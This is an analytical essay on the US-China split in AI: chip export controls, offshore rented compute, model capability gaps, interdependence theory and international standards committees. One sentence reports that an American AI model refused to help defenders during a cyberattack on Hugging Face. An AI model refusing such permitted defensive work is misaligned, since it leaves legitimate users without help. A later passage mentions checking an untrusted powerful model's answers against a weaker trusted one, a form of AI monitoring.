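# US-China fragmentation in AI: American influence over standards, insight into Chinese development, and the prospects for joint safety work

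## How far have American and Chinese AI separated?

American and Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) developed as parts of one industry. Chinese companies trained their models on American chips, researchers in both countries presented at the same conferences, and American investors held stakes in Chinese start-ups. The industry and its research community have been dividing into an American part and a Chinese part since 2019, when Washington began cutting the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei off from American technology. This division, whatever its cause, is called fragmentation. One cause is decoupling, which is deliberate government action to cut technological ties. Other causes include companies changing suppliers to save money and researchers moving for reasons of their own. Decoupling reduces interdependence, the condition in which each side would lose something it values if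 the ties broke.

American and Chinese AI have separated much more in some parts of the industry than in others. By late 2026 American companies had almost stopped selling AI chips in China. But anyone in the United States could download most of the leading Chinese models, and researchers of Chinese origin still made up about a third of the top AI scientists at American institutions. The computing power that Chinese companies rent in third countries is the hardest part to judge.

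### Why chips matter, and how the American controls work

An AI model consists of billions of numerical parameters. During training, the developer passes an enormous quantity of data through the model and adjusts the parameters slightly each time. This keeps thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks or months, and the chips must constantly exchange results. Running the finished model for users, called inference, takes far less work per request, but a popular service receives enough requests to fill data centres too. Training depends on fast arithmetic and fast links between chips, while inference depends more on how quickly a chip can read its memory.

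Analysts call the total supply of this computing power "compute" and usually measure it in equivalents of the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. China has plenty of data, engineers and factories. American policy concentrates on compute because, according to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, it is one of the few inputs that are both scarce and possible to control through the supply chain.

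Export controls require a government licence to sell or transfer specified technology abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the controls and decides on licences. US controls also cover many products that foreign companies make with American technology, including the chips that Taiwan's TSMC manufactures for Nvidia.

BIS announced its first sweeping controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They covered chips that exceeded set limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of links to other chips, as well as the equipment for making them, but not older generations of chips (Mondaq, *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries*, 2022). Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800 to fit under the limits, with slower links but roughly the same arithmetic speed as the original chips.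 Chinese customers bought about 237,000 of them in a year, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 estimate from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the test of link speed in favour of "performance density", which relates a chip's computing power to its size. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, to catch goods on their way to China through third parties, and added more chipmaking tools, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, had about 15 percent of the arithmetic power of the contemporary H200 but very fast memory, which made it a weak chip for training and a strong one for inference. Chinese companies bought some 1.5 million before the Commerce Department halted sales in April 2025. (Washington later permitted the H20 and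 the stronger H200, and Beijing told its companies not to buy them.)

A December 2024 rule extended US export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in leading AI chips, and to more equipment from outside the United States (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024).

The outgoing Biden administration then tried to regulate the worldwide supply of AI chips. Its "diffusion rule" of January 2025 let close allies buy freely, kept the near-ban on China, and capped sales to every other country, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia. BIS measured the cap in "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores a little under 16,000. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) calculated that the allowance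 of 790 million for 2025 to 2027 came to roughly 50,000 H100s per country. A government that aligned its own controls with Washington's could have had up to twice that. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but rescinded it only in November 2026, when it introduced a narrower replacement aimed at rented compute.

### Chipmaking tools and chips

Controls on chipmaking equipment have probably held China back more than controls on the chips themselves. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which China cannot buy. ASML is therefore a chokepoint, a supplier that others cannot easily replace, so whoever controls it can deny access. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an Asia Society report on Shanghai's World AI Conference of July 2026, says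 that its contributors' Chinese contacts put a usable domestic machine about five years away. China still imports tools for making older kinds of chip, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has pushed older machines far enough to make 7-nanometre processors for Huawei.

Huawei's weak point is production volume. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, by Wall Street Journal reporters in Hindustan Times, puts the company's planned 2026 output of its latest AI chip at about 750,000, far short of demand. In congressional testimony in June 2026, David Feith, an advocate of export controls, cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States that year. The estimate came from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls. But the research group Epoch AI reached a figure of a similar order of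 magnitude, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. It put Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 percent of the computing power that Nvidia ships worldwide and blamed a shortage of high-bandwidth memory.

Finished American chips no longer enter China legally in any quantity. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts Nvidia's share of China's AI compute market before the controls at about 90 percent. Brookings' commentary *Ball game's over* (2026) put the American share at "exactly zero" in June 2026 and argued that it had no prospect of recovering, because Chinese officials no longer regard American suppliers as reliable. The commentary misdates the October 2022 rules to September.

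The figure of zero covers only new legal sales, however, and Chinese data centres still hold chips from earlier sales and smuggling. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. About 460,000 of these had been imported legally, 450,000 had been smuggled in and 900,000 came from domestic makers; the companies rented the rest abroad. Of the figures for chips inside China, the smuggling estimate is the least certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used indictments and reports of the Chinese grey market to estimate that 660,000 had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

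TSMC and South Korea's Samsung were also still making chips designed by Chinese companies until November 2026, when new American rules led both to begin pausing shipments to customers including Baidu and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

### Computing power rented abroad

Until that same month, Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could lawfully rent them abroad. Non-Chinese operators owned the chips and housed them in data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Japan, and the Chinese customers used them over the network. Tencent struck a $1.2 billion deal of this kind in December 2025 for 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Japan (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), and other Chinese customers reserved capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. Alibaba and ByteDance moved part of the training of their main models offshore, according to Financial Times reporting summarised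 by Jacobs in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*. DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model startled American investors in January 2025, was the exception because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips in China before the bans.

Analysts disagree about how much Chinese developers rely on American chips offshore. Brookings judged that the offshore use "seems marginal", too small to show that they still depend on American chips. Two months later, Alvin Wang Graylin gave nearly the opposite account in the Asia Society's report. He wrote that practitioners in Shanghai placed Huawei's chips about two generations behind the leaders, and that training frontier models (those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time) still relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-generation hardware, accessed through offshore partners.

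Brookings and Graylin are partly describing different things. Brookings was writing about chip sales inside China and whether Chinese companies could manage without American suppliers if they had to, while Graylin was writing about where a handful of laboratories do their most demanding work now. The analyst Paul Triolo's views help to reconcile the two accounts. Brookings relies on him for the claim that domestic chips can now serve China's commercial and intelligence needs. But in the Asia Society report, he expects Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, to keep the main training of its flagships on Nvidia chips for as long as it can get thousands of Blackwells, and to move inference and later adjustments to Huawei's hardware first. On that view, Chinese chips are good enough for much of the work but still a poor choice for the largest training runs.

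But Brookings's word "marginal" looks wrong. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, stressed that nobody outside the cloud companies knows the true amount, and set very wide bounds. The central estimates are around a million H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November 2026, separates the clusters large and modern enough to train frontier models from the rest.

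| Estimate | Rented compute, in H100 equivalents | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | about 1.0 million (range 0.6 to 1.8 million) | more than a third |
| King, May 2026 | 670,000 to 9 million, probably near the lower figure | no estimate |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026, in ServerNews | about 1 million, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027 | about a fifth, rising to about a third |
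| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | about 1.2 million | about a fifth, but a third of what can train frontier models |

These estimates rest on leases, press reports and guesses about what went unreported, and ChinaTalk calls its figures illustrative. Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reported that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs of Blackwell chips in the latest models of DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. Those companies could have obtained such chips only by renting or smuggling them.

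The best evidence for Brookings's side may be still to come. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, has trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei chips, and DeepSeek has been training its next flagship, V5, on them, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. A strong V5 would show that Chinese hardware can be used to train a frontier model, though there might still not be enough of it. Since mid-November, DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read in order to prioritize training.

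Washington acted on 16 November 2026 to restrict Chinese companies' access to rented compute, with a rule that took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to any data centre abroad that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence for the chips they have in place, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A separate provision requires a licence for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has American headquarters or an American parent and the exporter reports the shipments monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists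 the United Arab Emirates, where only certain preapproved companies are exempt.

The rule exempts computing used solely to rank or recommend content and products, which is a large part of what ByteDance does. It also does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent computing in Virginia. BIS will decide applications case by case and has published no criteria. ChinaTalk calculated that each 10% of China's rented compute that the rule actually blocks would delay the growth of China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so the rule's effect depends mostly on enforcement.

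Even so, the rule's first effects came quickly. Nvidia told server makers to stop shipping to four Southeast Asian countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, which cites the Financial Times. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reported that Asian data centre operators began offering spare capacity to American customers, and that the hourly price of a leading Nvidia chip fell 7 percent in under a month. If the rule holds, American and Chinese AI will be much closer to the separation that Brookings described too early.

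### Models

Models move between the two countries far more easily than chips, though mostly from China to the United States. Chinese developers release most of their best work as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. Chinese labs earn little from text services at home, and Graylin reports that a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad. When the American model-sharing platform Hugging Face suffered a cyberattack in the summer of 2026, defenders turned to Zhipu's GLM-5.2 after an American model refused to help.

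The leading American companies keep their best models closed and do not offer them in China. Some of the models' capability still reaches China through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. American officials accuse Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale, and Beijing rejects the charge.

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reported in December 2026 that, on the newest general measure, the best Chinese models were about six and a half months behind the best American ones. That means they scored about as well across dozens of tests as the best American models had six and a half months earlier. The figure comes from the Institute for Progress, which used an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. It covers only released models, not those that either side keeps in-house. Because the gap is measured in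 time, the same six months can mean a larger difference in ability when progress speeds up.

The American lead in AI is smaller than the difference in hardware would suggest. According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), the United States has roughly 16 times China's training compute, which on the institute's analysis should put it about 13 months ahead, but China makes up around half of that gap through distillation.

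The two sides look almost level on a second measure, Arena, where users pick the better of two anonymous answers. In March 2026 the top American model scored 1,503 and the top Chinese model 1,464. Under the usual formula for these ratings, a 39-point lead means that users would prefer the American answer about 56 times in 100. The gap is often reported as 2.7 percent, which means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Arena measures how much people like ordinary replies, and two models that users like equally can still differ widely on hard technical work. A joint American and British assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese leader on public rankings, performed well below the newest American models in cyber capabilities. The index and the specialised tests are better guides to how dangerous a model is or how well it can do research, though Arena and price may be more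 useful for predicting what a business will buy.

### Research, people and money

The two countries still largely share open research. American export controls do not apply to published papers and code, and Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods. Developers in both countries also train on much of the same text. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese laboratories train largely on the Western internet because only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese. Official ties are more limited. When the two governments renewed their science and technology agreement in December 2024, they confined it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies.

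The American and Chinese AI workforces have separated less than the stories of prominent scientists returning to China suggest. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, according to research that Qian cites. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as the leading American laboratories and can offer less compute for experiments. However, the research tracked only people who had already moved, so it would not show a fall in new arrivals. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of them stay there to work. Beijing also limits travel by some AI staff, which makes it harder for them to leave.

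Investment once linked American and Chinese AI strongly, but the link is now weak. Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has prohibited some American investments in Chinese companies that develop advanced chips and AI systems, and required investors to report others. Heffernan puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the comparison is unfair to China because it leaves out Chinese state funds. Chinese AI companies still reach foreign shareholders through Hong Kong, and *Chinese Cloud Firms' AI Spending to Trail US Peers* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that the rating agency Moody's expects that Chinese cloud companies may sell more bonds offshore, some of them in dollars.

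### China's own levers

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, a group of metals used to make powerful magnets. These magnets go into electric motors, hard drives, weapons and the precision machinery of chip factories. China refines about 90% of the world's supply of the magnet metals and makes a similar share of the magnets. The ores are not especially rare, but competitors would need years to build enough refineries and magnet plants of their own.

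In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, Beijing used this position by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks, some foreign carmakers had stopped production lines because they lacked parts. In October 2025 Beijing extended the controls to five more elements and, copying the American method, claimed authority over goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. It also subjected exports for advanced chipmaking, and for AI research with possible military uses, to case-by-case review.

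Three weeks later Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. Beijing suspended the October rules for a year but kept the April licensing system, and Washington suspended a measure that would have extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Beijing has other sources of leverage, including its refusal to let companies buy American chips and the limits it has considered on exports of its most capable models, but only rare earths have visibly changed American policy. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* warned that the November 2026 rule on rented compute could provoke Chinese retaliation and damage the trade truce.

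## Why would a less dominant industry cost Washington influence and insight?

American chip companies have lost nearly all their legal sales in China, and Chinese open-weight models have found users abroad, including in the United States. Some American analysts think that Washington loses more than revenue when this happens. Their argument, put as premises and a conclusion, runs roughly like this:

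1. Many AI developers, in China and elsewhere, need American chips, cloud services or models and cannot easily replace them.
2. Washington can order American suppliers to stop selling, or to sell only on certain conditions. Developers who need the supply therefore have a reason to accept American rules about how they build and use AI.
3. Suppliers learn about their customers. Sales, technical support and joint research reveal something about what Chinese developers are doing and how much compute they have.
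4. If American companies lose their dominant position, fewer developers will need them and less information will reach them.
5. Therefore a less dominant American industry leaves Washington with less influence over global AI norms and less insight into Chinese AI.

The conclusion contains two separate claims, and a reader can accept either one and reject the other. The influence claim depends on leverage, the ability to change another party's conduct by offering or withholding something it needs. The insight claim is about visibility, or how much outsiders can learn about Chinese AI capabilities, resources, plans and safety practice.

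People who believe both claims could still disagree about what Washington should do. Some might want to sell China more chips to keep its developers dependent on them, while others might prefer to help American companies win customers in third countries.

### Power over a hub

Much of the theory behind the argument comes from *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019). The two political scientists thought that global networks usually become more lopsided as they grow. They were answering an older liberal view, which held that trade and communication make countries vulnerable to each other and that lopsided relationships tend to even out.

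A network consists of nodes, such as banks or companies, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to the nodes that already have the most ties, partly because a service is worth more when more people use it. As a result, a few nodes become hubs that handle most of the traffic. Businesses build hubs because they are efficient, but a government with authority over a hub can use it to coerce other countries. Farrell and Newman call this weaponized interdependence.

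A government that controls a network's hubs can cut an adversary off from the network, which is called the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through, which is called the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few observers could see everyone else. Britain had both kinds of power before the First World War. London was the centre of world trade, finance and insurance, so British planners could see where strategic goods were going and work out how to interrupt them.

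A country that controls a hub can make companies in third countries follow its rules even when they deal with someone else, because those companies need the hub. American chip controls work this way when they restrict which Chinese customers TSMC can serve. This power reaches further than one buyer's dependence on one seller. It also differs from the power of a large market, which lets a country demand concessions from foreigners who want to sell to its consumers.

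Farrell and Newman say a government can use a hub as a weapon only if it has physical or legal authority over the hub and the laws and agencies to exercise that authority. SWIFT, one of their main cases, shows why both conditions matter. It is a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks, and by 2016 it connected some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The European Union had SWIFT on its territory but had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office, so it could control SWIFT only when its member states agreed unanimously. Washington had that office and, working with its European allies, could both obtain SWIFT's data and have banks excluded.

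A large share of the world's internet traffic passed through American companies and cables, and after the attacks of September 2001 the National Security Agency collected it on an enormous scale. "This is a home game for us," said Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency. But no American agency had the power to make internet companies shut other countries out, and several administrations believed that an open network served American interests better.

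AI chips give Washington nearly the opposite combination. The Commerce Department has the legal authority to deny them, and one of its agencies does so regularly. But an ordinary chip sends its maker no data on what model the owner is training, or even on where the chip is. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of smuggled chips spans a very wide range, which suggests how little a dominant seller can know about its own products. Rented compute should reveal more, since the operator knows who the customer is and how many chips the customer uses, though many operators serving Chinese companies are not American. Open-weight models offer neither kind of power, because once a developer has published the weights, it cannot take them back from people who downloaded them or see what those people do with them.

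Farrell and Newman also expected governments to weaken their hubs by using them, because a country that is cut off, or fears it will be, looks for ways around the hub. They noted that Washington's initial decision to cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from American suppliers appeared to have prompted Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Vladimir Putin made a similar prediction about financial sanctions in 2014, when he said the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". Farrell and Newman thought this erosion would usually be slow. It could speed up if America's allies left, because those allies control other important hubs or could build them.

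China also has hubs, as its restrictions on rare earths showed in 2025. *The Weaponized World Economy* (Farrell and Newman, 2025) treats the "framework deal" that Washington announced with Beijing that June as a turning point in the global economy.

### Dominance, dependence and contact

The argument tends to merge dominance, dependence and contact, which can change separately. Dominance is a large share of a market or resource. American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies around 10 percent, according to an essay in Foreign Affairs. Spending is lopsided too. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025, while Alibaba planned a little over $53 billion across three years. Dependence is what the other side would lose if supply stopped. Contact is the movement of people and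 information between the two countries.

Huawei's position in 2020 shows that a country can have leverage in a market it does not dominate. The company looked likely to lead the world in 5G telephone networks, and no American company could build complete systems on the same scale. But *Symbiosis and Strife* (Danzig and Laskai, 2020) pointed out that Huawei's base stations needed American chips. Similarly, Beijing was counting on the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to make China self-sufficient, but SMIC relied so heavily on American equipment that its executives promised to comply with American export controls. They did so even though this suggested that SMIC would stop making chips for Huawei.

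The American space programme shows that a country can stay ahead of a rival with which it has almost no contact. American and Chinese space work had been largely separate for two decades when Matthew Daniels studied it for the same series of papers, and he expected the United States to keep its lead. But he listed a poorer understanding of the Chinese government's space programmes among the drawbacks of separation, so if he was right, the American lead did not prevent a loss of insight.

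Contact can also fall while trade continues. Under its China Initiative, from 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department charged about twenty researchers at American universities with hiding ties to the Chinese government. In *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"*, Bateman (2022) reported that many Chinese researchers left the United States as a result and that American academics became more reluctant to work with colleagues in China. The prosecutions had no obvious effect on Chinese companies' purchases of American chips.

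In 2020, Washington tightened controls on Huawei's chip supply but relaxed its rules so that American companies could work with Huawei in the committees that write technical standards. Officials had realised that these companies would lose influence in the committees if they stayed away.

Given these cases, the fourth premise, that losing dominance means losing both influence and insight, looks doubtful as a general rule. A country gains leverage when others depend on it, and insight when it has contact with them or can observe their traffic. Market share is a rough sign of both and can be misleading.

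### A worked example of declining leverage

The numbers in this example are invented. A buyer gets a value of 100 from the hub's chips and 20 from a domestic substitute, so it would be 80 worse off without them. Washington threatens to cut off the supply unless the buyer accepts a rule that would make it 30 worse off. If the buyer believes the threat, it should accept, because 30 is less than 80. The table shows what happens as the substitute improves.

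| Value of the substitute | Cost of losing the hub's chips | Does the buyer accept a rule costing 30? | Hub's share of the buyer's purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | Yes | 100% |
| 60 | 40 | Yes | 100% |
| 90 | 10 | No | 100% |

The hub's market share never changes, because the buyer prefers chips worth 100 to chips worth 90 as long as it can get them. But Washington's leverage falls by seven-eighths, a decline that sales figures alone would not reveal.

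Threats give the buyer a reason to improve the substitute. Suppose the buyer can spend 10 to raise the substitute's value from 20 to 60. The extra 40 matters only if the hub's supply stops. If the buyer sees a 10 percent chance of that, the expected benefit is 4 and the project is not worth the money. If a threat persuades the buyer that the chance is 50 percent, the expected benefit is 20 and the buyer goes ahead. The next threat is weaker, because losing the chips would now cost the buyer only 40, but it gives the buyer a reason to continue. Spending another 10 to raise the value from 60 to 90 makes sense if the buyer sees more than a one-in-three chance of a cut-off.

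The buyer has reason to invest in a substitute even if it expects to give in to every demand, because a better one limits how much Washington can ask for.

Something like this happened with satellites in the 1990s, when Congress decided to regulate exports of satellite technology like exports of weapons. Danzig and Laskai report that foreign customers, mainly in Europe, began designing their satellites without American parts, and that the United States lost influence over where the technology went. These customers were mostly allies, the group whose departure Farrell and Newman considered most dangerous to American power.

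Fox (2020), in *An Entwined AI Future*, made a version of the case that Washington could preserve its leverage by never making threats. She argued that reliable access to American chips would reduce China's incentive to develop its own, which would protect both American sales and the supply chain. The example supports her on the direction of the effect, since a buyer that sees little chance of a cut-off has less reason to spend money preparing for one.

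But the buyer may invest in a substitute anyway, because a president who makes no threats cannot promise that the next one won't, and the buyer can see what has happened to other companies. A substitute may also have benefits unrelated to a cut-off. If making chips at home brings the buyer jobs, exports and protection against foreign spying worth 12 in total, a project that costs 10 pays for itself even when the buyer sees no risk to its supply.

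China's history suggests that these other reasons for self-reliance are strong. Danzig and Laskai trace its leaders' suspicion of foreign dependence to the Communist Party's origins as a guerrilla force. The split with the Soviet Union in 1959 strengthened that suspicion, because the departure of Soviet advisers halted work on the Chinese atomic bomb. A national science plan in 2006 aimed to reduce foreign dependence. In 2013, Edward Snowden's disclosures gave Beijing evidence that networks built with American equipment could expose it to American spying. By 2015 China had set a goal of making 70 percent of its own chips within ten years. All of this came before Washington's measures against ZTE and Huawei. In *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (June 2026), Hass wrote that Chinese policymakers had incentives to push harder for a fully self-reliant chip supply chain. Analysts still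 dispute how much American controls accelerated an effort that was already under way.

Washington could also make the substitute more expensive. If controls on chipmaking tools raised the cost of the first improvement from 10 to 30, the buyer would need to see a 75 percent chance of a cut-off to justify the project on those grounds alone. Fox wanted the United States to keep selling chips while guarding the equipment and knowledge needed to make them. Danzig and Laskai also cite the view that controls on tools can preserve interdependence by stopping China from acquiring the means to do without American suppliers. This approach may be the most promising way to slow the decline in leverage, but it does not remove the buyer's motive to seek a substitute, and the controls on tools can look like a threat.

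The example leaves out what the supplier loses by cutting off a buyer. American semiconductor companies earned about a third of their revenue in China around 2020, according to research that Danzig and Laskai summarise. A buyer that knows this may not believe a threat to cut it off over something minor. Washington would then have less leverage than the table suggests, even when the buyer's substitute is poor.

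### Who has made the argument

Danzig and Laskai made versions of both claims at the start of *Symbiosis and Strife*, their introduction to a series of papers from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. They wrote that a country may gain leverage by threatening to withhold something its partner needs, and that a dominant supplier also has an advantage in gathering intelligence about the other side's efforts. They were describing technology in general, and the influence they had in mind was the power to prevail in a crisis, which is narrower than the power to shape global norms. They thought the relationship would be more stable if both sides felt vulnerable, so they did not want either country to seek as much leverage as it could get.

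Fox, a former acting US deputy secretary of defense, wrote the paper on AI in the same series. She warned that the United States would lose influence over norms if it stopped taking part in technical committees and working with other countries. These committees can set specifications that last for decades, she wrote, and China was sending large, coordinated delegations to them. Her argument about insight covered only testing. Americans would end up using some Chinese AI products, she argued, so they needed to know how developers had tested them, and ideally researchers from both countries would design the tests together. She would still have kept many test results secret, particularly for military systems.

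Both of Fox's claims depend mainly on contact. If she is right, even a dominant American industry would lose influence over standards if it stayed out of the standards committees, while a smaller one that took part could keep some.

Bateman, a Carnegie Endowment researcher who had worked in the Pentagon, treated influence mostly as bargaining power. He identified nine reasons for American technology restrictions, one of which is to gain general leverage over China. None of the nine is about learning what Chinese developers can do, though one would not expect a list of reasons for cutting ties to include that. He doubted that AI research and software made good chokepoints, because knowledge spreads quickly and algorithms are easy to copy. He thought advanced chips and the small pool of top researchers were more promising.

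Bateman's account of the trade talks in Donald Trump's first term also casts doubt on the idea that leverage lets Washington shape norms. Trump lifted the restrictions on ZTE as a gesture to Xi Jinping and suggested he might spare Huawei. In return he got Chinese promises to buy American farm products and open the market to American financial companies, but only weak commitments on intellectual property. Washington had a real threat against Chinese technology companies but used it for goals other than shaping norms. Bateman advised bargaining with technology controls only for a few supreme priorities, such as climate change. He also thought American leverage was generally strongest when several major countries acted together, which depends on diplomacy as well as market share.

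By 2025 it was common to describe the stakes of AI competition in terms of influence. Brands (2025) wrote in *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China* that the country that leads in an era's key technologies tends to set that era's rules. *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warned that China was ready to benefit as other countries reduced their reliance on American technology companies. That warning concerns third countries, where Washington has more to lose than in China because American AI companies already sell little in China.

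In *Count the Costs of Cutting Technological Ties with China* (2025), Farrell criticised American policymakers for concentrating on "the impossible task of severing the ties of technological interdependence". This criticism is sometimes useful to people who argue that a less dominant industry would cost Washington influence and insight, but it is an objection to complete separation and does not show that the existing ties give Washington either one.

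Elbaum and Segal asked in a Foreign Affairs essay that June how the United States could still benefit from AI if China won the competition. According to Semafor's *US should prepare for possibility of losing AI race to China* (2025), their advice included more open and attractive American models. They did not argue that Washington would lose its influence over norms or its knowledge of Chinese AI if it came second. In several of their proposals, they assumed that it could still lead. They wanted the US standards agency to promote new ways of evaluating models, and they wanted Washington to head an international effort to standardise the interfaces between models and other software.

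They were more worried that Americans might come to depend on Chinese models, which could give wrong answers, expose sensitive data or suddenly become unavailable. They proposed building applications so that companies could switch models quickly, and checking the answers of a powerful but untrusted model against those of a weaker, trusted one. In the worked example, the United States would be the buyer, improving its own substitute before anyone made a threat.

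## Does market share decide whose technical standards prevail?

A technical standard is an agreed specification for how to build, test or connect a technology. A standard can prevail because a committee adopts it, or because so many people use it that doing anything else is inconvenient, which makes it a de facto standard. Market share matters a great deal for de facto standards but much less in committees, where the votes belong to countries rather than companies. Even a de facto standard doesn't always come from the most popular product, because a developer can lead in one layer of the industry and still use a rival's conventions in the next.

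### How a committee makes a standard

The main committee for AI standards is SC 42, run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies, one per country. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 full members and 26 observers, with more than 800 individual experts. By then the committee had published 40 standards and was working on 61 more, on topics such as assessing an AI system's impact, measuring data quality, and auditing a company's management of AI.

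Under the rules for all ISO and IEC committees (ISO/IEC, 2026), a national body or one of a few other eligible organisations proposes a standard, nominates a project leader and tries to supply a first draft. Members normally have 12 weeks to vote. The proposal passes if two-thirds of the full members voting approve it and, in a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of those in favour promise experts to work on it. A country's no vote counts only if it gives a reason.

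The experts then agree on a working draft, and the members comment on it, usually for eight weeks. The committee's leaders judge when there is consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. Opponents have a right to a hearing but no veto. Every national body then has 12 weeks to vote on the draft. To pass, it needs the support of two-thirds of the full members voting, with no more than a quarter of all votes against it. If the experts make technical changes after that, the new text usually goes to another vote with the same thresholds. A project that has not reached this final stage within three years lapses unless it gets an extension of up to a year.

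If all 49 full members vote on a draft and no observers do, 13 votes against are enough to block it, because 13 is more than a quarter of 49. Denying the draft a two-thirds majority would take 17. The United States and China have one vote each.

Companies contribute experts and draft text to standards committees. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the American member of ISO, lists an industry standards committee, INCITS, as the administrator of the American advisory group for SC 42 (ANSI 2025). Company experts can also join the international working groups, where they sit in a personal capacity. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) write in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, a Carnegie Endowment article, that good drafts take a lot of time to write and that the people who write them early often have an outsized effect on the result. A rich company can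 afford to lend engineers to a committee for years, which gives a large industry an advantage when it takes part.

American participants are well placed in SC 42. ANSI runs its secretariat, and ISO lists an American, Wael Diab, as chair until the end of 2027. The 2025 business plan lists 15 posts leading working groups, of which Americans hold two and a Chinese expert holds one. Ireland, which has no major AI developer, holds three. These officers must set aside their national positions, so the posts don't give their countries extra votes. The distribution of posts bears little relation to AI market share.

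The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has 194 member states and more than 1,000 member companies, universities and other organisations, according to its *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, relies more on practitioners. Sheehan and Feldgoise see the ITU's telecommunications arm as the system's weak spot because its procedures make it easier for governments to push through standards for political reasons. Many companies have stopped taking part in that arm or following its standards.

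Most international standards are voluntary, but governments can give them legal force. World Trade Organization rules favour international standards over domestic ones when a country decides which products may enter its market. Sheehan and Feldgoise point out that China could get the ITU to approve a domestic specification and then impose it on foreign companies in China as an international standard.

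### Standards that no committee chose

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 to let programmers use its graphics chips for general calculation. It includes a way to program the chips, as well as libraries of finely tuned routines for common operations, such as multiplying large tables of numbers. Most AI researchers use a framework such as PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's routines for them, so they never write CUDA code themselves.

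In 2008 the Khronos Group, an industry consortium that included Nvidia, published OpenCL, an alternative to CUDA meant to let one program run on different companies' chips. AI developers mostly stayed with CUDA, which had better libraries for their work. As more people used Nvidia chips, more of them wrote software for CUDA, which gave later buyers a reason to choose Nvidia.

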